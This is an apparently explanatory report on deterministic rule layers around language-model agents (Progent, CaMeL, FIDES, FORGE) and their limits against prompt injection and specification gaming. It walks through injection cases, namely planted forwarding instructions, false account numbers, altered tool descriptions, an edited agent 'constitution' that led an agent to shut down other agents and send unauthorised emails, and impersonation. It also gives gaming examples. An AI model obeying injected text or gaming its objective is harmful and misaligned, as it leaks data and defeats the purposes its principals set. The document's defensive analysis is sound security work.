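# Whether deterministic rule layers around language models resist prompt injection and specification gaming

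## What a deterministic rule layer is and what it is meant to stop

A deterministic rule layer is ordinary program code that sits between a language model and the tools the model can use. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies now connect these models to tools such as email accounts, databases, payment systems and command lines. A model that works in steps and acts through these tools is called an agent. When the agent proposes an action, the rule layer checks it against fixed rules and allows, changes or blocks it.

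Developers hope rule layers will stop two failures in particular. One is prompt injection, in which someone plants text where the model will read it and the text changes what the model does. The other is specification gaming, in which the model follows the literal wording of a rule or goal but defeats its purpose.

### How an agent reads and acts

The model only produces text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer guide for Claude, the model emits a structured request, other code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The request, known as a tool call, names a tool and gives its arguments. For example, a call to an email tool might give an address, a subject and a body. The model then works from the whole conversation, including the result, and either proposes another call or answers the user. An agent could make hundreds of tool calls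 in a single turn, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), which describes the company's coding agent.

Ordinary code holds a tool call after the model requests it and before it executes, and a rule layer can act at that point. The guard is the part of the layer that checks one proposed tool call before it runs, and the policy is the set of rules the guard enforces.

Every web page, email or file that the agent retrieves joins the prompt, the same text that holds the user's instructions. Developers tag each part with its source, such as the user or a tool, but the model does not reliably go by the tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which tag a passage carried. The paper then applied the classifier to an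 ordinary conversation about gardening. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, style affected the scores more than the tags did. Passages in the style of a model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as the user's words. The same kind of measurement predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model confused roles least to 70% where it confused them most.

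*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the model's architecture. A conventional model starts from the same internal representation of a word whether the word appears in an instruction or in a document, and has to infer the difference from context. The paper's method rotates the representation of every piece of data by a fixed angle, so that data and instructions differ from the first layer on. To measure the effect, the researchers placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or among the data. A model should obey it only in the first case. Scores on this test rose by 12 to 44 percentage points, but many attacks still worked. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of attacks, and only from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. These were small models with no training against attacks, so the success rates are a poor guide to those of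 a current commercial product.

### Prompt injection and specification gaming

The programmer Simon Willison, who proposed the name "prompt injection", observed in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) that developers were building applications by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string. He compared this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes text from a web form as a command. Programs can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

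David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, took a similar view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025, arguing that prompt injection may never be completely cured because a model only ever predicts the next piece of text. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone with fewer privileges can induce to misuse its own. David C advises putting more effort into deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, and relying less on keeping hostile text away from the model.

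Prompt injection is content from a source without authority that changes what the model does. It is indirect when the content sits in data the agent retrieves, as when a job applicant hides a line in a CV that makes the screening model approve the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced the indirect form. It showed that an attacker could reach other people's systems by leaving text where a model was likely to retrieve it, whereas most people had until then assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper named email assistants as a target because they read strangers' messages, have access to personal data and can send mail.

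*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), a mathematical treatment of agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, distinguishes two ways an injection can succeed. It can make the agent issue a call outside the plan, or it can corrupt a value the plan uses. Task tampering, which means corrupting a value or a decision inside the user's own task without starting a new one, matters a good deal for what a guard can catch.

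Specification gaming comes from a different literature. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and collected around 60 examples. Most concerned reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside; the arm flipped the red block over. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course and went in circles hitting the same ones. Krakovna and colleagues blamed the task specification, not the learning method. They expected the problem to grow because a better learner can find loopholes that a worse one misses.

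An injection needs an attacker and a channel, while gaming can happen even when every input is honest. A defence that tracks where text came from can therefore help against injection but not against gaming. A check on the action itself works the same way whatever the cause. Suppose a shop requires approval for refunds above $50. If an agent proposes an $80 refund without approval, the guard blocks the call, whether it resulted from a stranger's email or the model's own shortcut. If the agent pays two $40 refunds for the same purchase, the guard allows both in either case, because each call satisfies the rule as written.

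### Rules in the prompt, learned judges and code

People use the word "guardrails" for mechanisms that fail in quite different ways. One is a rule written into the prompt, which the model may not follow. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated airline agent that can cancel a flight the customer has already taken, because the rule against doing so exists only in its prompt. Better models comply more often. On the same airline and customer-service benchmark, the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5. Both models are old by now, and newer ones may do better. The paper's objection would still apply, since a company that fears a single irreversible transaction wants to know whether it can happen at all.

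Another option is to have a second model monitor the first. Many commercial agent systems do this, according to *Tether* (2026), which presents a rule engine for command-line agents. A learned judge, or a smaller classifier trained to recognise attacks, can handle situations that no rule covers, but it also has to read the attacker's text. In 2022 Willison recorded a demonstration in which the planted text also addressed the detector, and the detector reported that nothing was wrong.

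In this report, a rule layer contains no learned part. It reads the fields of the tool call, compares them with the policy and returns a verdict, so the wording of an email cannot change the result of comparing two addresses. Research systems such as CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and FORGE build on this idea. Reinforcement learning has a similar component called a shield, which engineers compute from a formal specification to block or replace unsafe actions. The boundary is not always clear, because Hong and colleagues list several "programmable" products that use a language model to write the rules or carry out the checks, which makes them subject to the model's uncertainty.

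"Deterministic" means that the same input always gives the same verdict. The input includes the proposed call, the policy and any record the layer keeps of earlier steps. A classifier with fixed weights can also be deterministic, but an engineer can read a rule written in code and work out beforehand which calls it will refuse.

A deterministic guard can follow its policy exactly and still give the wrong verdict. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a policy language whose core has machine-checked proofs, gives two examples. If an attacker has altered the address directory, the guard follows its lookup rule correctly and approves a message to the wrong address. If the person who wrote the policy forgot a requirement, the guard cannot enforce it. A proof that the code follows the policy does not prevent either error.

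### The reference monitor and least privilege

The design predates language models. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force considered how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The threat was a legitimate user who could write programs, so locking the building did not help. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's solution, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

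Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody has grounds for calling the system secure. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, did not meet these requirements. Most of it ran with memory checks suspended, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to examine. The three requirements appear almost word for word in a current US government catalogue of security controls, in the entry that CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces.

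*Causality Laundering* (2026) applies these conditions to agents. Its guard is the model's only route to the tools, runs in a separate process that the model cannot alter, and consists of four deterministic layers that engineers can test separately. The only-route condition is hard to meet. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a guard at the level of tool calls can check only the actions an agent declares. A call that sends an email includes the recipient, but a call that runs a script may do many things that its text does not show. *Tether* tries to solve this problem.

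Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out the field's design principles. Agent developers most often cite least privilege, the principle that every program and user should have only the privileges the job needs, so that an accident or error does limited damage. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden, because a mistake in a list of permissions blocks something legitimate and somebody soon complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

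They added that checking every access requires a foolproof way of identifying who is making the request. On a shared computer in 1972, identification relied on passwords and locked rooms, and Anderson left it outside the reference monitor. With an agent, it is one of the main problems, because the request comes from the user's own assistant even when a stranger's text caused it. Some rule layers therefore attach provenance labels to data, which record where each piece came from and how far to trust it.

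### An email assistant with one rule

For example, the office manager of a small firm might ask an assistant each morning to read the overnight mail and send the bookkeeper a list of the invoices due, with amounts and account numbers. The assistant has one tool for reading the inbox and one for sending mail. The guard's single rule is that every recipient of an outgoing message must be on a list of three people: the manager, the bookkeeper and the firm's accountant.

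Suppose a stranger sends the assistant a message telling it to forward the firm's invoices to an outside address. The model takes this for an instruction and proposes a tool call to send them. The guard blocks the call because the address is not on the list of approved addresses, so the invoices are not sent even though the model obeyed the stranger.

Dongol proves a general result about a stricter guard, which permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. If each injection is a single call, and the timing of the model's compliance does not depend on secrets or on the guard's responses, an attacker who sees the content and order of outgoing messages learns only what the same agent would have disclosed anyway. However, the agent can no longer send a reply after reading the mail. The firm's assistant must reply, so its guard allows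 sending but limits the recipients.

Another stranger poses as a supplier and sends a false account number. The message need not contain any instruction. The assistant copies the number into the morning list and sends the list to the bookkeeper, and the guard allows the call because the bookkeeper is a permitted recipient. This is task tampering, which the rule does not prevent. The firm could add a rule that account numbers must match its own supplier file. That rule would catch the false number if the file is correct, but it would also delay payment when a supplier really has changed banks.

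Researchers usually describe such a system with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. The task success rate is the share of runs in which the agent completes the user's task correctly. In an invented example, a tester plants the forwarding message in 50 runs and the false account number in 50 others. Without a guard, the forwarding works 20 times and the false number reaches the bookkeeper 30 times, for an attack success rate of 50%. With the guard, the forwarding never works but the false number still gets through 30 times, so the rate falls to 30%. If the tester had tried only the forwarding message, the guard would have cut the rate from 40% to zero and appeared to stop every attack.

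An attack and the user's task can both succeed in the same run, so neither rate can be calculated from the other. For example, an unguarded assistant can forward the invoices to a thief and then send the bookkeeper a correct list. But when the false number gets through, the attack succeeds and the task fails.

Testers need the task success rate because a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure under Dongol's definition. Dongol therefore asks for a separate check on whether the agent still completes its task. If the firm's guard refused all mail, the attack success rate and the task success rate would both be zero. The list of three recipients also blocks some legitimate work, though less of it. If the manager wants a copy to go to a new auditor on five mornings in a hundred, the guard refuses and those five tasks fail. *Kairos* treats some such loss as unavoidable for any monitor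 that can only allow or block. The monitor can often trace only roughly where a piece of data came from, and nobody can write down in advance everything the user might intend, so it will either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

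## The case for enforcing security outside the model

People who put the security guarantee in code assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions and that nobody can predict when. They therefore ask what the agent could do if an attacker controlled the model, and write ordinary code to limit that. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) traces the approach to Anderson's reference monitor.

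### Assume the model is compromised

A defence that makes the model better at refusing still leaves some chance of failure, and the attacker chooses what to try. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so the probability is higher for an attacker who learns from each failure and lower for one who keeps sending the same blocked message.

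Another argument is historical. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) group prompt injection with buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in someone else's web page. In each case, one channel carries both commands and data. Developers brought the older attacks under control by changing the structure of the system, for example by marking memory as non-executable, and not by getting better at recognizing malicious input. Natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data, so they conclude that the structural defense has to go around the model.

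David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can call, and to work out the worst possible result. David C also recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that reads strangers' email would then have only the tools its owner would be willing to give a stranger.

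In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose the design principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while both the agent and its defences rely on current language models, so they describe six restricted designs that give up some generality.

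The most restrictive design lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. A customer-service bot built this way might give customers a link to their last order or direct them to the password settings, and nothing in the order could influence it. In a looser design, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to the boss, an injection in the calendar cannot add a call or change the recipient, although it can rewrite the body of the email. For sorting invoices, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest using a separate model for each file and allowing it to answer only yes or no. A malicious file can still be classed as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve the same result by sending a fake invoice.

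With such a limit in place, an engineer can work out the worst case from the policy without knowing how easily the model is fooled. Aljumaily and colleagues illustrated this in a simulation. As they made the model easier to fool, a warning in the prompt stopped almost no attacks. Attacks against their strictest guard succeeded somewhat more often, but the policy alone set a ceiling on the success rate, even when the model followed every injection. The simulation also assumed that prompt-based defences weaken under repeated attack, but the researchers' own runs with a real seven-billion-parameter model contradicted this for one combination of defences. Prompt-based defences may therefore work better than the simulation suggests, though the ceiling for the guarded agent does not depend on that assumption.

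### An integrity rule from 1977

Narisetty and colleagues compare the systems that follow this approach using Biba's 1977 security model, which protects data from corruption. Biba reversed the direction of the rules that Bell and LaPadula set out in 1973 for keeping secrets, under which a person may not read documents above their clearance or write to anyone below it. In Biba's model, a program that reads data less trustworthy than itself drops to the level of that data, and no program may write to anything above its own level.

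In an agent, reading a stranger's email lowers the model's trust level, and the model can then no longer authorise a payment. Both rules are necessary, because the first records the contamination and the second blocks the action. The only legitimate way to restore the trust level is endorsement, in which someone trusted, usually the user, vouches for the data or the action.

Biba's rules would have much the same effect as Dongol's stricter guard on the office assistant that emails a list of invoices. The assistant could not send anything after reading the morning's mail, even to the bookkeeper. The systems below all try to keep most of the protection while letting the agent finish its work.

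### Progent: rules on tool names and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) applies its rules to tool calls because an agent can affect the outside world only through them, and because code can easily check a tool name and typed arguments. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions such as an exact value, a numerical limit or a text pattern. The guard checks the forbidding rules before the allowing ones and blocks any call that matches no rule. Depending on the rule, a blocked call ends the run, goes to the user for a decision, or returns an error message so that the model can try something else.

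Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice headed "TODOs for the week". At the start, the policy permits only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent mail and send the summary to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A language model that maintains the policy then proposes rules that would allow the agent to read mail, look up the user's Slack name and send Slack messages. These rules add permissions, so they need approval. After the agent looks up the Slack name, the policy model restricts messages to that recipient. This change takes effect immediately because it only removes permissions.

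One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the guard blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email. The agent receives an error message and then posts the summary.

It may seem odd to let a language model write the policy when the aim is to avoid relying on one. Shi and colleagues deal with this by checking each change with ordinary logic. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. Any other change counts as an expansion, even if it also removes some permissions. The rules are logical formulas, so an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a formula can ever be true, can compare the two policies for all possible arguments at once. Narrowings take effect automatically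 and expansions wait for approval. Between approvals, the permissions can therefore only shrink or stay the same:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

The policy model reads the attacker's text when it drafts a change, but a draft that adds a permission cannot take effect on its own. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

The guarantee rules out a silent gain in privileges, but not a wrong initial policy or an approver who accepts a bad request. In the example, Alice's to-do list and the stranger's injection both arrive by email and require new tools, so the solver flags both, and someone or something else has to tell them apart. The operator can deny every expansion, approve every expansion, set rules for particular tools or ask a person. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues had the approver accept everything, to imitate a careless user. With that setting, monotonic confinement no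 longer limits what the agent can gain, and the protection depends on whether the policy model proposes the wrong permission.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people who write the rules by hand also make mistakes. An organisation can at least add fixed rules that override the generated ones, so that no task-specific policy can allow a call the organisation has forbidden.

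Shi and colleagues do not aim to stop two kinds of attack. The first uses only the privileges that the task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer one of several valid products. The second targets the text that the agent writes for its user. Progent also differs from Biba's model because it does not record where an argument's contents came from. Its Slack rule fixes the recipient but accepts any message, regardless of who influenced the wording. Narisetty and colleagues describe this as approximating the integrity rule with patterns on arguments.

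Similar rules can act earlier, while the model is still writing the call. *Only What You've Signed up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CoDA that does this with diffusion language models. These models start with noise and revise a whole stretch of text over many steps, whereas most language models write from left to right. At each step, CoDA finds the parts of the call that the policy governs, such as the recipient, and replaces the model's probabilities there with the closest ones that satisfy the policy. If the user asked to share a report with Alice for viewing only, an injection cannot turn the finished call into a public link with editing rights. CoDA takes the policy as given, so any mistake in the policy carries over into the call. It also requires control over how the model generates text, which a guard that checks finished calls does not need.

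### CaMeL: a plan written before anyone opens the mail

With Progent, the model that reads the stranger's email also chooses the next tool call. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to the quarantined model, which has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

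To summarise the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the text under a name such as VAR1 and returns only the name. When the privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2. The privileged model then sends a command to display VAR2 to the user. An instruction hidden in the email therefore reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot act on it. Willison allowed the controller to pass an answer back to the privileged model only if the controller could check that the answer belonged to a fixed set of categories.

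*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) traces privilege separation to operating systems, where a process with full privileges serves unprivileged ones through a narrow interface to limit the damage from a break-in. According to the paper, most system-level defences against prompt injection use some version of this separation.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes software harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the protection. It also assumes that the user's own request is safe, which is false if someone has tricked the user into pasting in hostile text.

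Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a further flaw. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, so anyone who can plant text in them can make it return a different one. The privileged model, which never sees the planted text, will then follow the steps the user wanted but have the document sent to the wrong address.

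The DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to deal with this. In Willison's example, a user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address from it, and calls the email tool with that address and a fixed message. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone, so nothing in the email can add a step.

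CaMeL's own interpreter then runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it. The address came from the email, so it counts as untrusted too. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies the email tool's policy, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policy already lists the address as trusted, the interpreter sends the message. If the address is unknown, the interpreter can prompt the user to approve it.

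The CaMeL paper calls these records capabilities. In computer security, the word already referred to an unforgeable token that identifies an object and grants rights to it. CaMeL's capabilities are closer to what this report calls provenance labels.

CaMeL prevents untrusted data from adding steps to the program, and it lets a value reach a tool only if the value's record satisfies that tool's policy. In Biba's terms, the privileged model keeps its high integrity level because it never reads lower-integrity data. The interpreter applies the rule against writing upwards to each value separately, and the user's approval serves as endorsement. Checking values separately is more flexible than lowering the whole agent's integrity level, because one suspect value does not prevent the agent from using the others.

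The quarantined model can still return false content, such as a misleading summary, and according to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes attacks that turn text into other text. The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two side channels in its own system, through which information leaks without any tool sending it directly. One exploits steps that depend indirectly on private data, and the other exploits errors that an attacker can provoke. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and a user who sees too many approval requests may stop reading them.

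### FIDES: labels that combine

A program written in advance suits a task whose steps are clear from the request. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025), instead keeps the ordinary loop in which the model looks at results and chooses the next call. It gives each piece of data in the loop an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing the people who may read it.

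When the system combines two pieces of data, the result inherits the restrictions on both. It is untrusted if either piece was untrusted, and only people who may read both pieces may read it. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both. Mathematically, the labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

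The language model is the difficult case because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input affected its output. Costa and colleagues therefore label the output with the join of the labels on everything the model was given. As a result, one untrusted email in the conversation makes every later proposal untrusted.

The guard reads these labels before each call, and Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

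- A consequential call may run only if the decision to make it and all of its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends information may run only if everyone who will receive the information is allowed to read it.

The confidentiality policy alone prevents an injection from making the agent show a document to anyone outside its list of readers, though the injection can still steer the agent. If only the integrity policy is enforced, private data can reach people outside the list, but only through a decision made in a trusted context, and Costa and colleagues assume that the user intended such a disclosure.

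Suppose the user asks for a summary of the three latest emails to be sent to a named colleague on Slack. In the ordinary loop, the emails enter the conversation. Under Biba's model, this lowers the conversation's label to untrusted, so the guard blocks the Slack message even if all three emails are harmless.

FIDES avoids this by storing the emails in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model calls a quarantined model to summarise the emails, and the summary goes into another variable. The model then calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and that second variable as the message. Both the decision to send and the recipient come from a trusted conversation. The message is untrusted, so the operator needs a more permissive policy that requires the call and the recipient to be trusted, but not the text. Willison's original pattern keeps all outside content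 from the privileged model, whereas FIDES hides a result only if it would make the conversation's label more restrictive.

Some tasks require the model to learn something from the untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the agent to check the same emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES has the quarantined model answer yes or no, and shows the main model only that answer. The label also records the data's type, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, a choice from a fixed list carries a little more, and free text has no limit. A policy can therefore accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but reject free text.

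This breaks the strict integrity rule, since a stranger's email now affects whether the agent acts. Costa and colleagues accept the exception because a single bit is unlikely to carry an injection. Under the exception, the email can't change which tool the agent uses, but the stranger may still get a false meeting into the calendar, because the quarantined model also extracts the date and participants from the email.

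Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. Under this property, as long as the agent takes the same steps, changing the secrets in its stored data changes nothing that an outsider can see. Formally, let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the data that differ only in their secrets, and so look identical to an outsider. If g is the combined effect of a particular sequence of steps on that data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also look identical to the outsider.

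The definition does not cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of steps. If the agent messages a colleague only when a private email mentions redundancies, the message's arrival reveals something about the email, whatever the message says. A stronger property, non-interference, would prevent this. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would in effect bar the agent from any publicly visible action after it used a tool that might read secrets. Their model also leaves out clues such as timing and the size of network traffic.

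### FORGE: rules over what happened before

A label summarises the history of a piece of data, but some rules depend on the history itself. For example, a company may permit a database query only if a supervisor approved it earlier in the same session. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built FORGE to enforce such rules (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). FORGE records each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, a logic language from database research.

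In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor and email the summary. The document contains an injected request for internal data. The agent reads the document, opens a sensitive internal file and proposes an email to an outside address. In the graph, arrows lead from both the vendor's document and the internal file to the proposed email.

The policy builds its verdict from simpler facts. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. It carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries one. Because each definition refers to itself, it follows the arrows back through any number of steps. The rule that blocks the email is then a single line:

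`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The guard must deny any action that sends something outside, is tainted and carries a secret. A denial overrides any rule that allows the action, and if no rule matches, the operator's default applies. FORGE stops the email before it is sent and returns an explanation to the agent.

The same rule would allow the email if the agent had read only the vendor's document. Biba's model would block it because untrusted text influenced an outgoing action. This policy prevents a leak but still lets a stranger cause an email that contains no secrets. That limitation comes from the policy, not from FORGE, which can enforce many others. Palumbo and colleagues also used FORGE to enforce FIDES's policy and a version of Bell and LaPadula's rules. In a programming assistant, they used it to stop code from being published until security scans had covered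 every recent edit.

The formal guarantee is that an action the policy denies never runs, provided that the guard intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the facts in the graph are accurate. Given these conditions, the guarantee follows almost directly from the design, so most of its value depends on how well a deployment meets them.

FORGE intercepts actions by wrapping the functions that common agent frameworks use to run tools, along with two widely used libraries for web requests. It does not intercept code that opens a network connection by another route. An extra arrow in the graph at worst causes unnecessary blocking, but a missing one hides an influence from the policy, so FORGE draws an arrow from everything in the model's message history to its next output. This makes it as cautious as FIDES about what the model may have used. Arrows can still be missing if a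 single wrapped function starts several tasks at once and FORGE does not record their messages separately.

Unlike Progent, FORGE needs a fixed policy before the agent starts. Palumbo and colleagues chose this so that the guarantee would not depend on how a language model interprets each request, and they accept that the policy cannot adapt to unforeseen tasks. A language model can help translate written company rules into Datalog, but the translation is not guaranteed to be correct, so someone has to check it. A policy can also consult a classifier, whose answer may be wrong.

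### When a stranger's text has to decide

All these systems work best when the user's request specifies what the agent should do. But many useful requests require the agent to read something and act on what it finds, so each system needs some form of endorsement. CaMeL can ask the user, Progent refers new permissions to its approver, and FIDES can let a small answer through. With FORGE, the policy author has to decide in advance. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks an agent can perform securely.

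Asking the user to approve actions is the most common answer, and perhaps the weakest. In 2023 Willison expected people to learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a human reviewer, with no other guard, facing a fully compromised model that kept asking for approval. The model got a severe action approved in nearly every episode, even when the simulated reviewer never grew tired, because a small chance of error on each request adds up. A fixed limit on requests per episode bounded this risk. The error rates are assumptions, not measurements of real people, but the same arithmetic counts against detectors. The result suggests that approval should come after a deterministic guard has removed the worst actions.

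Even a sound guard lets through false content in permitted actions. Aljumaily and colleagues give the examples of an untrue statement in a report the agent is allowed to write and a fraudulent link in an email to a permitted recipient. They found that further checks on arguments could not eliminate such cases. They rated the harm as low, but their scale assigns severity by tool, so a false report gets the same rating whatever it says. For the firm with the office assistant, a false account number in the bookkeeper's list could cost more than a leaked invoice.

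## The case that rules move the weak point, and the case for training the model

If the office assistant's guard checks account numbers against the firm's supplier file, a fraudster will try to get a false entry into that file. Critics of rule layers say this kind of problem is common, because a fixed rule is only as reliable as its input, and much of that input comes from strangers or from a learned model. Other critics argue that an agent meant for open-ended work needs to take actions nobody can list in advance, so the model itself has to become hard to fool.

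### What a fixed rule takes on trust

A guard's decision depends on the policy, the labels on the data, the descriptions of the tools, the values in the call and the record of earlier events. Anyone who can influence one of these may be able to change the decision without editing the guard's code.

Outsiders can sometimes write part of the policy. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder, so a stranger's settings could take effect first. *Caging the Agents* (2026) recounts how an outsider persuaded an agent to co-write a "constitution" and keep it in an online document that the outsider could edit. After later edits, the agent tried to shut down other agents and sent unauthorised emails. In that case the model itself read the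 rules, but a guard that loaded its policy from the same document would also have enforced the edits.

A trusted author can also permit more than they realise. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could send data only to approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. Someone outside the company reported that a planted file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account at that address. The guard checked the destination, which was approved, and correctly allowed the upload. Anthropic now treats each approved address as permission to use every function available there.

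Labels can become wrong when data passes from one agent to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents that each ran CaMeL, which writes its plan before reading any outside data. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. Neither of the first two agents showed the database text to its planning model. But the coordinator put the summary into its written request, and the notification agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction. An instruction planted in the database was therefore treated as trusted, and the notification agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies on tool calls for this test. A plain list of permitted recipients would still have blocked the email,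 but a rule that relied on labels would have used the wrong label.

Security designs also tend to treat tool descriptions as trusted. Under Peters-Gill and colleagues' definition, a secure plan can depend on them. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts a 2025 demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs, in which a harmless-looking tool changed its description after installation. The new description led the agent to misuse a messaging tool that the user had already approved. A guard that checked only tool names would not have caught this, because the tool was approved. Anthropic points out that a user can lock a locally installed tool to one version, but the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after approval.

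The values in a tool call often come from text the agent has to read. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, give the example of an agent that settles a dispute over a damaged item. The user told the agent to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. The agent has to call the refund tool whichever amount it uses, so a rule about which tools it may use cannot separate the right call from the wrong one.

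A provenance label could help here, because a policy can require the amount to come from the order record. But the label shows only where a value came from, not whether it is true. A single trust level for each source may also be too coarse, since the buyer has the authority to explain why they want a refund but not to decide how much they get. Zhang and colleagues therefore define prompt injection as content that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to determine. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, a lie in that reason would be misinformation, not an injection.

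Rules about earlier events need a complete record of them. Anthropic expects attackers to target the memory that agents keep between sessions, because an injection stored there loads again each time the agent starts. If the record resets each day but the agent's memory persists, text from a stranger's email could return the next day as the agent's own notes, with nothing linking it to the email. The record must also identify people correctly. *Caging the Agents* cites another case in which an outsider took over an agent by changing a display name and contacting the agent through a different channel. A rule requiring the owner's prior approval would have accepted approval from the impostor.

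### Guards with a model inside

Some guards have a learned model inside the decision itself. Hong and colleagues call a guard symbolic if it reaches its verdict by deduction in program code, and neural if a model writes its rules or helps to run them. They place several systems that look like rule layers in the neural group:

- GuardAgent has a language model write the guard's code.
- NeMo Guardrails lets developers program the rules, but uses models as judges when it runs them.
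- ShieldAgent relies on a model to find the relevant rules and carry out the checks.
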